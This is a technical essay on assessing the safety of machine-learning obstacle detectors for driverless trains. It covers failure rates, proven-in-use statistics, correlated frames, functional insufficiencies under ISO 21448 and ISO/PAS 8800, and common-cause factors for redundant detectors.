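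Schäbe and Braband (2015) derive the Poisson process differently in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*. They treat each software fault as a separate stream of failures whose timing may be irregular. Grigelionis proved in 1963 that the combination of many such streams is approximately a Poisson process if the streams are independent and each contributes very little. Data that Littlewood cites on large IBM systems give some support to the assumption that each fault rarely causes a failure. About a third of the faults in those systems would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

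Braband and Schäbe, who made this argument, later proposed counting a learned model's errors towards the allowance for random failures. In 2020, they called the model's statistical behaviour a "key difference" from conventional software, but by their earlier argument conventional software has a failure rate too. The difference is probably in the size of the failure rate. The standards assume that development measures make it negligible for conventional software, whereas the developers of the obstacle detector have measured a miss probability of one in 1,000.

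### What has to stay the same

The derivation assumes that the operating profile is stable. Suppose again that the detector misses 5% of obstacles in snow and 0.05% otherwise. If a train encounters one obstacle per 1,000 hours in any weather, the failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour in snow and 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at other times. If it snows for 1% of the operating hours, the average is about 10⁻⁶ per hour. That average is right for the year but 50 times too low on a snowy morning, when several trains might miss obstacles within hours of each other.

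A profile can also shift without anyone noticing. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. According to Schäbe and Braband, one of its software faults took effect only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. The fault had been there from the start, but the failure rate probably rose as the operators became more skilled.

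Each encounter also has to be independent of the ones before. Ladkin and Littlewood show that a program that stores earlier inputs can still meet this condition. For example, a program that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to store recent readings, but engineers can treat the whole series of readings as one input. They can do the same for a detector that compares recent frames, provided it clears its memory before the next encounter.

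The weights must stay unchanged. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat a program as new after a fault is corrected and to count only the failure-free operation since then, because a bad fix can make the program arbitrarily less reliable. A supplier who retrains the detector after five years of service would therefore start counting again from zero.

The records must include every failure, but missed obstacles are hard to record. If a person steps off the track just before the train arrives, there is no collision, and nobody learns that the detector reported "clear". An operator who counts only collisions will underestimate the miss rate. To find the other misses, somebody has to review the recordings or compare them with data from another sensor.

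### Proven in use

If software has a failure rate, failure-free service should be evidence that the rate is low. Suppliers call this a proven-in-use argument and mostly use it for existing products that were not developed to the relevant standard. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the part of the parent standard that describes techniques, gives guidance on the calculation but sets no requirements.

The calculation is the same as for a test without mistakes, with hours in place of test cases. A supplier who has seen no failures in 3/λ hours can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below λ. For 99% confidence, the supplier needs 4.6/λ hours without a failure.

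Published tables differ on the hours for each SIL. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the table from Annex D. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives figures one tenth as large. Braband and Schäbe give figures only for SIL 1 and SIL 4, which they take from their 2018 handbook chapter with Gall.

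| SIL | Annex D, 95% confidence | Ladkin, 95% confidence | Braband and Schäbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁶ hours | 3 × 10⁵ hours | 3 × 10⁶ hours |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁷ hours | 3 × 10⁶ hours | not given |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁸ hours | 3 × 10⁷ hours | not given |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 3 × 10⁸ hours | 3 × 10⁸ hours |

Each SIL covers a tenfold range of rates. The Annex D figures are for the strict end of each range, and Ladkin's are for the lenient end. Braband and Schäbe's figures match Annex D at SIL 1 and Ladkin at SIL 4, so they rise only a hundredfold from SIL 1 to SIL 4, although the rates differ a thousandfold. In 2015, Braband and Schäbe had used 300,000 hours for SIL 1. A supplier can avoid the confusion by dividing 3 by the function's own TFFR.

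Showing that the obstacle detector meets a TFFR of 10⁻⁶ per hour requires three million hours without a miss, which would take the fleet of 100 trains six years. Those hours would include only about 3,000 encounters with obstacles. The track would be clear the rest of the time, and running on clear track provides no evidence about missed obstacles. At SIL 4, even Ladkin's lower figure would take the fleet 600 years.

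The test is also hard to pass. A detector that misses obstacles at exactly 10⁻⁶ per hour has only a 5% chance of completing three million hours without a miss. For a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is about 28 times lower than the target.

Schäbe and Braband report that the 2003 edition of EN 50129 recommended a million operating hours and at least two years' experience to show high confidence by use at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A million hours without a failure supports a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the SIL 1 band. The recommendation may make sense alongside other evidence, but that much operating experience can't demonstrate a SIL 3 or SIL 4 rate by itself.

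They also apply the method to the Therac-25. By a rough estimate that counts each treatment as an hour, the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without an accident before the first overdose. This is far short of 300,000 hours, so a proven-in-use argument would have failed even for SIL 1.

### The dispute over such statistics

Ladkin calls Annex D "not a helpful guide", and he and Littlewood complain that some developers want to put their operating hours into the table and read off a SIL. They accept the mathematics but insist that its conditions must hold rigorously, including that the past and future input distributions be identical, not just similar.

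They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The maintainers never record that combination in the operating history because it isn't part of normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the new input distribution differs from the old one at only a single point. In another case, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

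Ladkin thinks it is nearly impossible to assess an operating system this way, because all the inputs between start-up and shutdown count as one input, and hardly any such sequence occurs twice. In Ladkin's view, the assessment would require the same sparse set of sequences to occur again.

That seems too strict. An opinion poll can predict an election even though most voters were not polled, as long as the pollsters drew their sample fairly from the electorate. Similarly, no two encounters on a railway produce the same images, but past encounters can be used to predict future ones if they are a fair sample of the kind the train will meet. That condition is demanding but possible to meet. Schäbe and Braband take this more relaxed view, requiring typical and similar environments and accepting Poisson assumptions that hold approximately.

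Daniels and Tudor reject the approach for most software. They point out that a program that mishandles leap years could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failure, and fail the next day. A counter that overflows on its 65,536th use would pass 65,535 tests in a row. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, likewise does not accept software failure rates in safety assessments the way it accepts hardware rates.

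The leap-year example shows how a sample can miss the conditions that cause a failure. All 35,040 hours came from a period without a 29 February, much as a detector's first 3,000 hours of service might come from a period without snow. The other two examples depend on software that accumulates internal state as it runs. If a detector carries no state from one encounter to the next, it doesn't matter whether 3,000 encounters come from one train or 100, provided they cover the same lines, seasons and weather.

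In the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Squair (2013) went further and argued that a thousand or a million hours of operation have no bearing on software safety, because the failures of interest are systematic. Squair's example was a program with a fatal fault that testing has not found. Operating hours cannot show that such a fault is absent, but they can still show that the program rarely meets the conditions that trigger it, and a failure rate describes only how often that happens.

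Practical doubts may matter more. Another message titled *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* reported that the German national committee considered the criteria in IEC 61508 inappropriate, and that most people thought it implausible for companies to have good enough data even for SIL 2. Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that engineers could in theory use statistical techniques on trained networks, but that these techniques remain controversial for safety-related software.

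*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that machine-learning failures are too novel and nondeterministic to quantify as engineers have done for control systems. However, a frozen detector is normally deterministic. Novelty is a better reason for doubt, because the sample used to estimate the failure rate doesn't include new kinds of obstacle.

Apart from Squair's, these objections mostly concern whether anyone can meet the conditions, so they do not refute the idea that a deterministic program has a failure rate. The conditions are in some ways easier to meet for a detector than for an operating system, since an encounter has a clear beginning and end and the right answer is usually obvious afterwards. But they are also harder to meet because a detector's inputs come from an uncontrolled outdoor environment.

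### Twenty frames are not twenty chances

Developers often test a detector one frame at a time, but the train's safety depends on how the detector performs over a whole encounter with an obstacle. Suppose an encounter covers 20 frames, the detector misses the obstacle in 10% of frames, and the train fails to brake only if the detector misses it in all 20. The probability that the train fails to brake then depends almost entirely on how the misses in different frames are related.

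If the frames were independent, the probability of a miss in all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, the rate would be 10⁻²³ dangerous misses per hour. The average wait for a miss would be around 800 million times the age of the universe, which is not a credible figure for a camera.

At the opposite extreme, all 20 frames of an encounter might have the same outcome. The detector would then miss one obstacle in ten, which gives 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour.

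A more realistic detector might be blind to one obstacle in 1,000, such as a dark tarpaulin, and miss any other obstacle independently in about 9.9% of frames. The overall miss rate per frame is still 10%. The probability per encounter is

$$0.001\times 1+0.999\times 0.099^{20}\approx 10^{-3}$$

The second term is smaller than 10⁻²⁰, so practically all the danger comes from the blind spot.

| How the frames are related | Misses per frame | Misses per encounter | Dangerous misses per hour |
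|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²³ |
| Blind to one obstacle in 1,000, otherwise independent | 0.1 | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Fully dependent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |

The same per-frame measurement is therefore compatible with hourly rates that differ by a factor of 10¹⁹. Consecutive frames are rarely close to independent, because they show the same object in the same light through the same dirty lens.

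All three cases fit one formula. Let θ be the probability that the detector misses a given obstacle in any one frame under given conditions, and assume the frames are independent once θ is fixed. Then

$$p=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta^{20}\big]$$

averaged over all encounters. The twentieth power makes easy obstacles irrelevant and leaves only those with θ close to 1. The detector need not be completely blind to them. If θ is 0.9 for one obstacle in 100, the detector sees each of these in two frames out of 20 on average, but it still misses 0.01 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2 in 1,000 encounters.

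Doubling the number of frames to 40 would cut this last figure to about 1.5 in 10,000, but it would not help the detector find the dark tarpaulin. More frames or a faster camera can compensate when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when the detector never recognises it.

Developers should therefore count encounters rather than frames when they test. If they film 1,000 encounters and collect 20,000 frames, they can estimate the miss rate per frame precisely. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 obstacles is of the kind the detector cannot detect, and then the recordings will contain no evidence of the main danger.

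### Random for the requirement, systematic in service

Pai encounters the same problem in the aircraft braking system that detects No Entry signs. The safety assessment allows at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images.

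To find out how good the network must be, Pai models each image as an independent trial with the same miss probability *q*. The probability of failing to confirm the sign is then

$$\sum_{k=7}^{12}\binom{12}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{12-k}$$

It reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *q* is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Pai puts the missed sign in a fault tree alongside the random hardware failures and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice.

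Pai first models the misses as random, then observes that the network is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier images, so its answers are systematically right or wrong. The 12 images come from one approach to one sign, so they are correlated and the independence assumption fails.

Pai defends the requirements by arguing that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, and that any network that meets the requirements will also meet the safety target. But a network can meet the per-image requirement and still miss the safety target. If it missed the sign in all 12 images on one approach in ten and in none on the other nine, its miss rate per image would be 0.1, as required, but it would fail to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

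However, Pai permits the independent model only for setting requirements. Developers must use correlated images to verify all the requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, and a network like the one above would fail that test. The figure of 0.1 per image is therefore a useful design target, but the safety argument depends on tests of complete approaches.

Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent images to estimate the error per image closely enough. Recording 2,200 approaches with 12 images each would not be enough, because images from the same approach aren't independent. To support the limit per taxi operation directly with 95% confidence, developers would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign, assuming one sign per operation.

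### Dividing up the images

Looking inside the network is one way to make better use of test data. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose this for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. They aim to estimate the probability of what they call a systematic classification error, so they too see no contradiction between a deterministic cause and a probability.

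In Part II of their report, Peleska and colleagues analyse the layers of a trained network and the mathematical transformations between them to identify clusters and partition all possible input images into equivalence classes. The bound on the error comes from Part III, where they use these classes in a statistical test that estimates the remaining error probability and gives an upper confidence limit for it. They argue that testers need this knowledge of the network's structure to show that their tests have covered its neurons and connections thoroughly.

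As with snow and clear weather, the overall error probability is the average of the classes' error probabilities, weighted by how common each class is in service. Testers who draw images without knowing the classes may never sample a rare one, even if the network gets every image in it wrong. If they know the classes, they can check which ones the tests have missed.

The partition still needs an operating profile, because the weights in that average come from the railway, not the network. Deriving the classes from the network's own structure may also be a weakness. If the network processes a dark tarpaulin much as it processes empty ballast, images of both could end up in one class, and tests on the ballast would provide little evidence about the tarpaulin. An error probability per image is also not a miss probability per encounter, because the frames of an encounter are correlated.

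### When the profile changes

Software that has worked for years can fail when its operating conditions change, as happened with the Ariane 5 rocket. The rocket's developers reused a navigation subsystem from Ariane 4, which had been flying since 1988. The subsystem contained a fault that Ariane 4's flight profile never triggered. Ariane 5 had a greater horizontal acceleration, so on its first flight in 1996 a number became too large for the program to convert, and both the main and back-up computers crashed. Schäbe and Braband note that the new flight path would have invalidated any argument from the old flights, however many there had been.

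A detector's rate can change less dramatically. Suppose the railway moves the trains to a line where 10% of encounters happen in snow instead of 1%. With the same miss probabilities as before, the detector now misses

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0005 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻³ obstacles per encounter

or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The weights are identical, but the rate is more than five times as high. If people trespass on the new line twice as often, the number of encounters rises and the rate goes up again.

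The developers could do this calculation because they had measured the miss probability in snow. It cannot be done for conditions that nobody has tested. Peleska and colleagues restrict their proposal to trains running at up to 120 km/h because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. Pai similarly treats the miss probability as constant only while the input distribution is stable.

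The smaller the claimed miss probability, the less the profile can change. Suppose a share δ of encounters is of a new kind and the rest are as before. In the worst case the detector misses every new obstacle, and the miss probability rises from *p* to almost *p* + δ. If *p* is one in 1,000, one new obstacle in 1,000 encounters can double that probability. For a TFFR of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the detector could miss only one obstacle in a million, and a new kind of obstacle that turned up once in a million encounters could account for all the permitted misses. This partly settles the dispute over whether profiles must be identical or only similar. Similarity is enough for a modest claim, but for the strictest rates the profiles have to match so closely that Ladkin and Littlewood are nearly right to demand identity.

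After the move to the snowy line, an operator who only counted misses would be slow to notice that the miss rate had risen. The fleet of 100 trains has about 500 encounters a year, so the expected number of misses rises from one every two years to between two and three a year, and each may be an accident. Weather records would show the extra snow within a single winter. If the developers have kept separate miss probabilities for each condition, the operator can then recalculate the rate before enough misses have occurred to measure it.

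## Do these errors need a category of their own?

A failure rate measures how often a detector misses obstacles, but developers can't tell from it which obstacles those are or what to do about them. The car industry has organised the work of finding and correcting these misses around a third class of problem, which engineers call a functional insufficiency. The detector works as built but is not good enough for the situation it has met. Supporters of the third class argue that such a miss is not a random hardware failure, because no part has worn out. They say it is not a systematic fault in the old sense either, because the code is correct and nobody can point to a mistake like the typing slip in the braking table.

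### Harm without a fault

The term "functional insufficiency" comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Functional insufficiencies include gaps in the specification, where the developers did not specify the right behaviour, and performance limits, where a sensor or program cannot do what they specified. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, still covers broken hardware and ordinary software bugs.

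An insufficiency does no harm until circumstances expose it. ISO calls those circumstances a triggering condition. *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) explains the term as the specific conditions of a scenario that set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Suppose a person in a long grey rain cape crosses the line at dusk and the detector reports "clear". The detector usually recognises people in capes at noon and people in ordinary coats at dusk. The insufficiency is that it cannot recognise a person when a cape hides the body's outline and the contrast is low. The triggering condition is the cape and the dusk together.

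Burton's example is the experimental Uber car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car did not correctly detect the pedestrian, and the safety driver did not notice that anything was wrong. ISO 21448 covers both problems, because it includes foreseeable misuse, such as a human supervisor who stops paying attention.

Developers need to find triggering conditions before the public encounters them. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), they usually define where and when the system will operate, look for conditions that could expose a weakness, combine each condition with a driving situation to make a test scenario, and then judge the result by how the vehicle responds. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) adds that some hazardous scenarios are unknown when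 the analysis starts, and that the aim is to reduce the number of both known and unknown ones.

Waiting for unknown conditions to appear in service is slow. The fleet of 100 trains encounters obstacles about 500 times a year, so it would take 20 years on average to meet a condition that occurs once in 10,000 encounters.

### Three kinds of error in an AI element

ISO applied this scheme to AI in cars in December 2024. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also proposes a causal model of the insufficiencies, which developers use to derive safety requirements.

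A flipped bit in the detector's weight memory is a random hardware error, and code that swaps the red and blue channels is a systematic error. The missed person in the cape looks like an output insufficiency. Labelling mistakes are harder to place. If the people who labelled the training images marked crouching workers as "clear", that is a mistake in development and could be a systematic error, but its effect in service is an insufficient output. The categories overlap because "output insufficiency" describes what the detector puts out, while "systematic error" describes where the problem came from.

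Sensors raise the same difficulty. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts faults by root cause, so a worn light detector is a random hardware failure, crashed firmware is a systematic fault, and light scattered by spray is a performance limitation. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense belongs partly under ISO 26262 and partly under ISO 21448. A camera that loses its calibration with age could fall under either, depending on the analysis.

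AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that ISO considers it impossible to set detailed process or product requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document focuses instead on principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

Supporters of a separate category often describe these errors in terms of uncertainty. The *safeAI Blog* of IABG, a German engineering company, makes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent randomness such as measurement noise or the roll of a die, and epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, for example when the developers had too few training images.

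The case of the person at dusk may involve both. Photon noise matters more in poor light, and more training images will not remove it. But if the developers never photographed anyone in a cape, the training data also has a gap that more images could fill.

A failure rate can describe misses caused by noise. If testers repeat the same approach at dusk 1,000 times and noise makes the detector miss the person 30 times, the miss probability for that scene is about 3%. Multiplying that probability by the number of such encounters per hour gives the hourly rate of misses.

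Lack of knowledge cannot be expressed as a rate in the same way. Whether a frozen detector recognises a particular cape in a particular image is already determined, and a developer who would guess at even odds has not discovered that the detector misses half of all capes. The developer can, however, state a degree of confidence in a rate. With 10 misses in 10,000 encounters, the upper 95% limit was about 1.7 in 1,000. With 100 in 100,000, the best estimate is still one in 1,000, but the limit falls to about 1.2 in 1,000 because the extra tests reduce the developer's uncertainty, even though they don't prevent any misses.

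Sometimes engineers cannot even calculate a confidence limit. Burton separates uncertainty that they can express as a probability from uncertainty that they can only describe through plausible scenarios, without statistics. There are also circumstances that the system cannot recognise as uncertain, and these require measures outside the system. A circumstance can move from one category to another. Once somebody has thought of capes at dusk and counted how often they occur, they become part of the operating profile, and engineers can assign a rate to the resulting misses as they would to any others.

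*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that all machine-learning models are stochastic and therefore have both random and systematic errors, so new standards must address both. This argument supports new rules more than a third category of error. The paper also uses these terms as they are used in measurement, where a random error is the scatter between repeated readings and need not involve a hardware failure.

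### The German series and λ_AI

The German electrical engineering association VDE has a series of rules, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, for "autonomous/cognitive systems" in any industry. Its life cycle follows the pattern of IEC 61508. VDE (2023) put the length of the series at almost 600 pages. The part on individual technologies, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (VDE, 2025), has an edition dated July 2025.

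*A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) describes the core of the series, which was still in development at the time. It treats AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software, mainly because engineers cannot trace a requirement to a part of a neural network as they would to a unit of code. Each type of AI therefore gets its own development process, called a blueprint. It starts from the requirements and the level of trustworthiness the system needs, and ends with a trained element and a number, λ_AI.

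Putzer and Wozniak wanted λ_AI to resemble λ, the failure rate of hardware. Engineers might then have added the two in a fault tree, much as Braband and Schäbe suggested in the same year. But Putzer and Wozniak call λ_AI a "confidence level". Confidence in a detector rises as it improves, whereas its failure rate falls, and a confidence of 95% can't be added to a rate of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. They gave no formula for λ_AI and left its definition to later papers. No public method for calculating it appears to have followed.

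The series still covers uncertainty itself. The Johner Institute article *Why VDE-AR-E 2842-61 trustworthy AI systems doesn't just apply to development*, to which Putzer and Rasmus Adler of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE contributed, lists the uncertain output of data-driven models among the development risks that the series addresses. It presents uncertainty as something the series adds to existing regulations.

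In *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme*, a talk that draws on the series, Adler (2022) gives three reasons why an output may be wrong: the trained model has inherent limits, the input may be poor, for instance because of rain, and the place of use may differ from the one the developers had in mind. Adler proposes putting a "wrapper" around the model that estimates the chance of a wrong output while the system runs, using, for example, a rain sensor and GPS. In Adler's illustration, this chance is 32% at a confidence of 95%. Unlike λ_AI, the wrapper keeps the error probability separate from the confidence in it.

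A wrapper with a light sensor could make the train slow down at dusk, but it would not account for the danger of the cape. Suppose one in 100 encounters at dusk involves a person in a cape, and the detector misses half of these people. Capes then add only half a percentage point to the average miss probability at dusk, so the wrapper might report a risk of around 1% for an image in which the real risk is 50%.

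Work on measuring uncertainty has continued outside the series. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* introduces a January 2024 German specification on the subject. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a project that supports the development of an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223.

### How ignorance weakens a safety argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the vocabulary of ISO 21448 to examine what a test result can prove. They regard a model as acceptably safe if its outputs meet the safety requirements with high enough probability, given the conditions for which the developers designed it. For the obstacle detector, the developers want to know *p*, the miss probability per encounter in service. They can only measure λ_M, the share of misses in *n* test encounters, where *m* is again 1 for a miss and 0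 otherwise:

$$\lambda_M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}m(x_j)$$

The measured value gives each test encounter equal weight, regardless of how common it is on the railway. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap".

A confidence interval covers only part of this gap. Burton and Herd use the economist Sheila Dow's scale of uncertainty, which rises from chance variation in the world to statistical uncertainty in a measurement, then to doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and finally to doubt about whether anyone understands the structure that produces the events. A long series of tests can resolve the statistical uncertainty without resolving the doubts above it.

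Suppose the developers simulate a million encounters without a miss. They can be 95% confident that the miss probability is below three in a million for encounters of the kind they simulated. If the simulator dresses everybody in coats or orange vests, the result does not apply to people in capes. With the figures above, one encounter in 5,000 involves a cape at dusk and the detector misses half of these people, which adds 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter. So although the developers' arithmetic was correct, the true miss probability is more than 30 times the limit they calculated.

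Burton and Herd look for such weaknesses in a safety argument's assumptions, its evidence, and the steps from evidence to conclusion. The assumption that the simulator's clothing represents what people wear is unsound. Evidence is weak if the testers filmed actors in a bright studio and darkened the footage afterwards. A good detection rate in single frames doesn't justify the conclusion that the train will brake in time.

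The paper's remedies for a pedestrian detector include a simpler requirement, narrower operating conditions and continued observation in service. For example, developers could require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, so nobody has to define what a person looks like. This would suit a train that brakes for almost anything on the track. The paper concludes that a safety argument for machine learning needs both numbers and qualitative reasoning. It covers only functional insufficiencies and leaves systematic faults and random hardware failures to a separate argument.

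### The person in the cape under each scheme

The same missed person creates different work for the supplier depending on the classification.

| Scheme | Classification of the miss | What the supplier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50129 and EN 50716 | Systematic failure | Correct the gap in the data or requirements and repeat the tests. Follow the measures for the SIL. Calculate no rate. |
| Braband and Schäbe | Charge to the random-failure budget | Estimate the rate of all misses and keep it, together with the hardware rate, within the TFFR. |
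| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiency exposed by a triggering condition | Test capes at dusk, improve the detector or restrict operation, and search for other conditions. Compare the remaining risk with a criterion set in advance. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Output insufficiency | Do the same, trace the cause to the data or the model, and set safety requirements for both. |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Uncertain output of an AI element | Follow a process designed for this type of AI, measure the uncertainty and respond to it, for example by slowing down. |

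The supplier can meet the TFFR without fixing this problem or even discovering it. The detector misses people in capes at dusk at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a tenth of its total miss rate of 10⁻⁶. If the TFFR is 2 × 10⁻⁶, the detector passes. A test of 10,000 ordinary encounters would include only about two people in capes at dusk, too few to reveal a pattern. A tester who followed ISO 21448 and suspected that low contrast causes misses could stage 100 encounters with people in capes at dusk and would see about 50 misses.

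Classifying the error as systematic would oblige the supplier to correct the fault once somebody had found it, but would help much less in finding it, because code reviews and branch tests would not reveal a missing cape. Afterwards, EN 50129 would let the supplier count the remaining misses as zero. ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and Burton and Herd note that these can be numerical, such as an accident rate.

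### A new class or an old one renamed?

Critics can reply that a functional insufficiency is usually just an incomplete specification. ISO 21448 itself counts specification gaps as functional insufficiencies, and EN 50129 already counts human errors in specification among the causes of systematic faults. Performance limits are similar. If a camera is not sensitive enough for dusk, only a new design or operating rule will help, which meets the IEC's test for a systematic failure.

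*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) takes this position on medical devices, calling biased data sets and fragile models systematic errors because they result from an imperfect design process, as software bugs do. The remedy is also familiar, because looking for triggering conditions is a form of hazard analysis. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures and Proability*, describes hazard analysis, and a specification based on it, as a main instrument against systematic failures.

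The critics are mostly right about the definitions, except perhaps for the foggy and noisy images. But a category can be useful even if most of the errors in it also belong to another. Engineers who look for broken parts or coding mistakes will find neither in the detector that misses the cape. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* similarly criticises hardware techniques for focusing on failing parts and so missing failures that emerge from the behaviour of the whole system. The term "functional insufficiency" directs attention to the limits of a working system, and ISO 21448 lists tasks for dealing with them.

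The lack of a SIL table is a bigger problem. ISO 26262 has its own integrity levels for cars, and a grade below the lowest level called QM ("quality managed"). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module graded QM may create a hazard by failing to identify objects, although nothing electrical has failed. A functional insufficiency can cause harm whatever the component's integrity level. There is also no table that converts an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 into a SIL for a train's braking function.

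A third class could even become a loophole. The supplier could claim SIL 1 based only on the detector's hardware and code, and list the 10⁻⁶ misses per hour under a separate heading with no limit. To prevent this, the railway would need a rule requiring functional insufficiencies to be counted against the TFFR.

### What railway engineers have adopted

The railway standards have no class for functional insufficiencies. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) compare guidance for railways, roads and aviation and find that the railways lag behind. EN 50716 mentions AI but gives no guidance on when or how to use it. Car makers have ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the machine-learning processes in Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing development work. Aviation's planned process standard for AI, ED-324, had missed its target of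 late 2024 when they wrote. Thomas and Conrad expect the railways to adapt approaches from the other sectors in the coming years.

Railway researchers have already taken up much of the work without the formal category. According to Thomas and Conrad, safe.trAIn, the German project on driverless regional trains, used a "landscape" of AI safety concerns to guide its safety argument and derive verifiable requirements. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, present this as a method for autonomous systems in general. safe.trAIn's strategy also includes monitoring in service, for example to detect images unlike those in the training data. Thomas and Conrad want the design of the whole system to compensate for what they call the "capability insufficiency" of machine-learning components.

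They also recommend dividing the operating conditions into very small domains, an idea from earlier research. One domain might be a person in dark clothing, at dusk, in light rain. Developers would write requirements for each domain, check that the training data represent it, and test the detector in it. This would help connect requirements with tests, which is otherwise difficult for a neural network, and make a known triggering condition hard to overlook.

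The number of domains grows quickly, though. Five levels of light, six kinds of weather, four seasons, ten types of obstacle and five kinds of surface or clothing make 6,000 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 1% takes about 300 encounters without a miss, so showing it for every combination would take about 1.8 million. The tests would include capes only if someone had listed them as a kind of clothing.

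## Can two learned channels be multiplied like independent hardware?

Adding a second detector seems a cheaper way to reduce missed obstacles than staging 1.8 million test encounters. Railway engineers routinely duplicate hardware to reduce dangerous failures. If two relays each stick once in 1,000 demands, independently of each other, and either can apply the brakes, both will stick together once in a million demands. Failures caused by corrosion are nearly independent, but failures caused by a shared design mistake are not. Whether detector errors are classed as random or systematic therefore matters more for a pair of detectors than for one.

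Suppose the driverless train carries two learned detectors, each of which misses one encounter in 1,000, and brakes if either reports an obstacle. If they miss obstacles independently, the pair misses

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ of encounters

or 10⁻⁹ per hour, at one encounter per 1,000 hours. This is in the SIL 4 band, whereas the rate for one detector alone is in the SIL 1 band.

If the detectors have a tenth of their misses in common, perhaps because neither recognises a dark tarpaulin, the pair misses about 10⁻⁴ of encounters. That is 100 times as many as if the misses were independent, even though each detector's own miss rate is unchanged. The resulting rate of about 10⁻⁷ misses per hour is in the SIL 2 band.

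### Common-cause factors

When one shared cause makes both channels fail together, engineers speak of a common-cause failure. They often represent it with a factor β, the share of each channel's failures that also affects the other channel. If each channel fails with probability *p*, the pair fails with probability

$$p_{\text{pair}}=\beta p+\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2$$

| Share of misses in common (β) | Pair's misses per encounter | Pair's misses per hour | SIL band |
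|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| 100% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

The shared misses account for most of the pair's miss probability once β exceeds *p*, which here is one in 1,000. Beyond that point, halving each detector's miss probability roughly halves the pair's, whereas it would quarter the pair's if the detectors' misses were independent.

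For duplicated hardware, analysts typically set β between 1% and 10%, depending on how well the designers have separated the channels, for example by using separate power supplies and cable routes. But two computers with identical weights will miss the same tarpaulin even if their power supplies and cables are separate, so β for misclassifications is close to 100%.

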